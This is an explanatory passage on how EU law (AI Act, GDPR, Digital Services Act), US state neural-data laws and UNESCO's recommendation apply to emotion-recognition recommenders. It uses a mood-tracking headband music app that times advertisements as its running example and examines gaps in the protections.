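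Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Getting someone to order a dessert they didn't want would hardly qualify, but gambling offers that arrive whenever a heavy gambler feels worst might. The ban covers techniques that distort behaviour even if that wasn't their aim, so it could apply to a system that learned the timing by itself, though the company would no doubt dispute that the technique was "purposefully" manipulative.

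A second ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. It may protect a teenager or someone with a depressive illness, but probably not an adult who has had a bad day, even though the advertiser wants to know about that bad day.

The Act also bans AI that infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't affect the listener at home, but an employer who gave the headband to staff and tracked their moods would break the law. According to The Hacker News, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) found patent records suggesting that many technology companies are interested in data on workers' emotions.

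Since 2 August 2026, anyone who operates an emotion recognition system has had to tell the people exposed to it that it is running. They must do so by the first time someone encounters it, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. But the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says the notice does not have to explain the system's purpose. An app that used emotional data to time advertisements would therefore satisfy this duty by telling users only that it recognises emotions. Breaching the duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* points out that giving the notice does not make an otherwise unlawful use lawful.

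Emotion recognition is also on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A listed system can sometimes avoid being classed as high-risk if it poses little risk, but not if it profiles people, as this one does. Its maker will have to manage risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy. The accuracy requirement could be hard to meet because most sensors track one person's feelings only weakly.

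None of those high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments from July, moved the date for listed uses to 2 December 2027. It also keeps a rule that exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launches the app before that date and leaves the design alone could avoid the high-risk duties indefinitely. An important open question for a recommender is whether regular retraining on new listeners' data would count as a significant change.

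So in December 2026 the app has to avoid the banned practices and tell its users that it recognises emotions. The AI Act does not otherwise stop the company from using a user's low reading to sell them desserts.

### Data protection and the rules for platforms

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, fills some of that gap. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including a valence estimate, whatever signal the estimate came from. The company needs a legal basis, such as consent, and has to explain why it collects the data. It cannot later reuse the data for an incompatible purpose, so if it collected readings to choose songs, it could not quietly pass them to its advertising team. It could, however, name both purposes at the start and ask for consent to each.

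Stricter rules protect certain categories of data, including health data and biometric data used to identify someone, but emotion is not one of those categories. One evening's reading of −0.4 is probably not health data, while two months of readings from which the company inferred depression probably would be. In 2022, in a Lithuanian case about publishing the name of an official's partner, the EU's Court of Justice held that data can belong to a protected category even if it reveals the sensitive fact only indirectly.

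A user can also object to direct marketing at any time, and the company then has to stop using her data for it. This is probably her strongest right against the dessert advertisement, but she won't think to use it unless she suspects that her mood affects what she sees.

The Digital Services Act adds rules for recommenders on online platforms, meaning services that publish their users' material. Platforms must state in their terms the main parameters of their recommendations and any options for changing them. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess systemic risks, including serious harm to people's mental wellbeing, and offer a version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling. No platform may target advertisements through profiling that uses the GDPR's protected categories of data, or show minors advertisements based on profiling.

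A small company is exempt from most of these platform duties. A music service that offers only tracks licensed from record labels is probably exempt too, because its users do not supply the material. A video site that ranked uploads by valence would be covered if it was large enough. Even on such a site, a campaign timed to the days when teenagers in general feel low, as in the 2017 case, would not profile any individual.

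Since October 2025, a separate EU law has required advertisers to get a person's explicit consent before using their data to target online political advertising at them. Advertisers may not use the protected categories for this profiling at all.

### Neural data in American state laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but several states have added "neural data" to the information their own laws protect. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the laws of the first four states to do so. Their definitions depend on the distinction between the central nervous system, which is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system, which is the network of nerves that connects them to the rest of the body.

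| State | In force since | What counts as neural data | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Measurements of central or peripheral activity that a device can process | Protects them only if someone uses, or intends to use, them for identification |
| California | January 2025 | Measurements of central or peripheral activity | Leaves out anything inferred from non-neural information |
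| Montana | October 2025 | Measurements of central or peripheral activity, and data that neurotechnology captures | Leaves out physical effects such as pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Measurements of central activity | Leaves out the peripheral nervous system |

The headband measures the brain, so its readings meet the basic definition in all four states, but the protection varies widely. Colorado's law does not protect a listener whose app uses EEG to choose songs rather than to identify her. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) finds Montana's framework the most extensive of the four, with detailed consent rules for collection and marketing. But Montana's law imposes its duties on "entities", which it defines as organisations that offer genetic tests or handle genetic data. Victory suspects that legislators accidentally kept this definition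 from the older genetic privacy law they were amending. If courts read it literally, the strictest rules will not apply to a music app.

California treats neural data more strictly than other personal information only if a company uses it to infer characteristics about someone. An app that estimates feelings arguably does this. Connecticut's law is the most useful to the listener because it requires a company to get her consent before selling the data or using it for targeted advertising.

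Two more states have passed laws that are not yet in force. Vermont's starts in January 2028 and uses Connecticut's definition. According to Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), it applies to any company that processes the neural data of 3,000 consumers, whatever its revenue. Companies will need consent, and the processing must also be reasonably necessary for the purpose of collection. Cooley, a law firm that advises companies, raises the possibility that a company might declare targeted advertising as one of its purposes from the outset, then argue that using the data for advertising is necessary for that purpose. If courts accepted this argument, the necessity requirement would do little to restrict companies.

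Vermont also passed a bill on "neurological rights", but legislators removed its enforceable duties, leaving a statement of principle and an order to study the subject. Individuals cannot sue under Vermont's main privacy law either, since only the attorney general enforces it. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) notes that a few bills proposed in 2026, including two in Illinois, would let people sue.

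Delaware's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, goes further in one respect. According to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026), it adds neural data to the sensitive categories and also protects inferences that reveal a sensitive category. A company that inferred a medical condition from someone's pulse or clicks could therefore come under the stricter rules. The announcement does not list passing moods as a sensitive category.

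### UNESCO's recommendation

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees, and advises against non-medical use by children and young people, whose brains are still developing. It also calls on governments to regulate products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction, a description that fits the headband app fairly well. The Recommendation covers brain signals and other data from which someone could infer a person's mental state.

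The recommendation is not legally binding. Governments that follow it would have to write its principles into their own laws, and a listener cannot enforce it against a company.

### Does a pulse, a face or a click escape?

A company could try to avoid the rules for headbands by estimating valence from another signal. The table shows how each rule would probably treat three other signals. The rows for American states cover only their neural data provisions, but other parts of their privacy laws may still protect the same information.

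| Rule | Pulse | Face on camera | Clicks and watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: emotion recognition | Applies | Applies | Probably does not apply |
| AI Act: harmful manipulation | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| GDPR | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Digital Services Act, on platforms | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Colorado | Only for identification | Probably does not apply | Does not apply |
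| California | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply | Does not apply |
| Montana | Probably does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Connecticut, and Vermont from 2028 | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| UNESCO (not binding) | Applies | Applies | Arguable |

The uncertain entries depend on whether data is measured or inferred. Peripheral nerves help set the heart rate, so a lawyer could argue that a pulse sensor measures their activity. The company would answer that the sensor measures blood flow and that any nerve activity is inferred from it, and California's law excludes such inferences. Under the AI Act, an unusual typing rhythm might count as a behavioural characteristic, but a record of skipped songs is harder to fit into the definition of biometric data.

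Victory argues that such distinctions are misplaced, because an emotional state inferred from someone's heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech is as sensitive as one inferred from her brain activity, and may reveal more. But a law that covered all nervous activity would cover nearly everything people do with a computer, since even typing and moving a mouse involve the nervous system. Victory suggests that legislators decide which uses or outcomes worry them and regulate those. For a recommender, that could mean a ban on timing advertisements by estimated mood, whether the estimate came from a headband or from listening history.

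### What the safeguards leave open

Processing on the device keeps the recordings off the company's servers, where employees, hackers or the police might access them. Amazon's Tone feature worked this way, and so do some versions in Meta's filing. But on-device processing does not limit what the device does with the result. A phone could download ten advertisements, pick the one that suits a low mood and show it at the right moment without sending out any readings, and the company would see only that its sales had gone up. There may also be a legal gap, because the AI Act's duty to inform falls on whoever operates the system in a professional capacity. A company whose software runs entirely on a customer's phone might claim that the customer is operating it for personal use.

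Deletion protects against uses that nobody can foresee today. The Colorado Sun (2025) quotes state senator Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law, asking what companies will be able to read in five years from data they collect now. But deleting a recording does not delete what the company has already learned from it. The valence estimate may stay in the user's profile, and a model trained on her responses still works after they are deleted. Deletion also does not undo the effect of the advertisement she saw.

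Keeping emotional data away from the advertising team is a more direct answer to the dessert problem, but the team may still be able to infer a user's mood from the app's recommendations. Suppose 30 percent of a listener's evenings are low, and the app plays a soothing playlist on 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the others. Anyone who sees that the playlist is on can infer a low evening with 77 percent confidence, without any sensor data. The better the app responds to her mood, the more its choices reveal it. The separation would have to cover the recommendations as well as the readings to be effective.

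A rule against misusing emotional data would have to cover more than advertising. A company could use low mood readings to decide when to offer a subscription, or to promote songs on which it pays lower royalties. Limits on selling data don't cover these uses, because the data never leaves the company. Delaware's new limit is among the strictest. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* (2026) explains that a company may sell sensitive data only if the sale is strictly necessary for something the consumer asked for, and only with clear notice and her consent. Even under this rule, an app that sold advertisers time during a user's worst half-hour but kept the readings to itself might not count as selling data.

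A user can withdraw her consent later, and the GDPR requires that withdrawing it be as easy as giving it. Consent works best when the app asks about each purpose separately and still plays music if she refuses the advertising. A valence estimate would make it easy for the app to choose a moment when she is tired or upset to ask, and consent works badly under those conditions.

One person's consent also cannot cover everyone the system affects. In an example from Meta's filing, a device logs a laugh with a friend at dinner, but the friend has not consented. Other people's data can also make a refusal less effective. If a listener takes off her headband and withdraws her consent, the company has to stop relying on that consent to process her data. But it may still have her listening history, and it can use data from other people's headbands to infer how songs like the ones she plays usually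 affect people like her.
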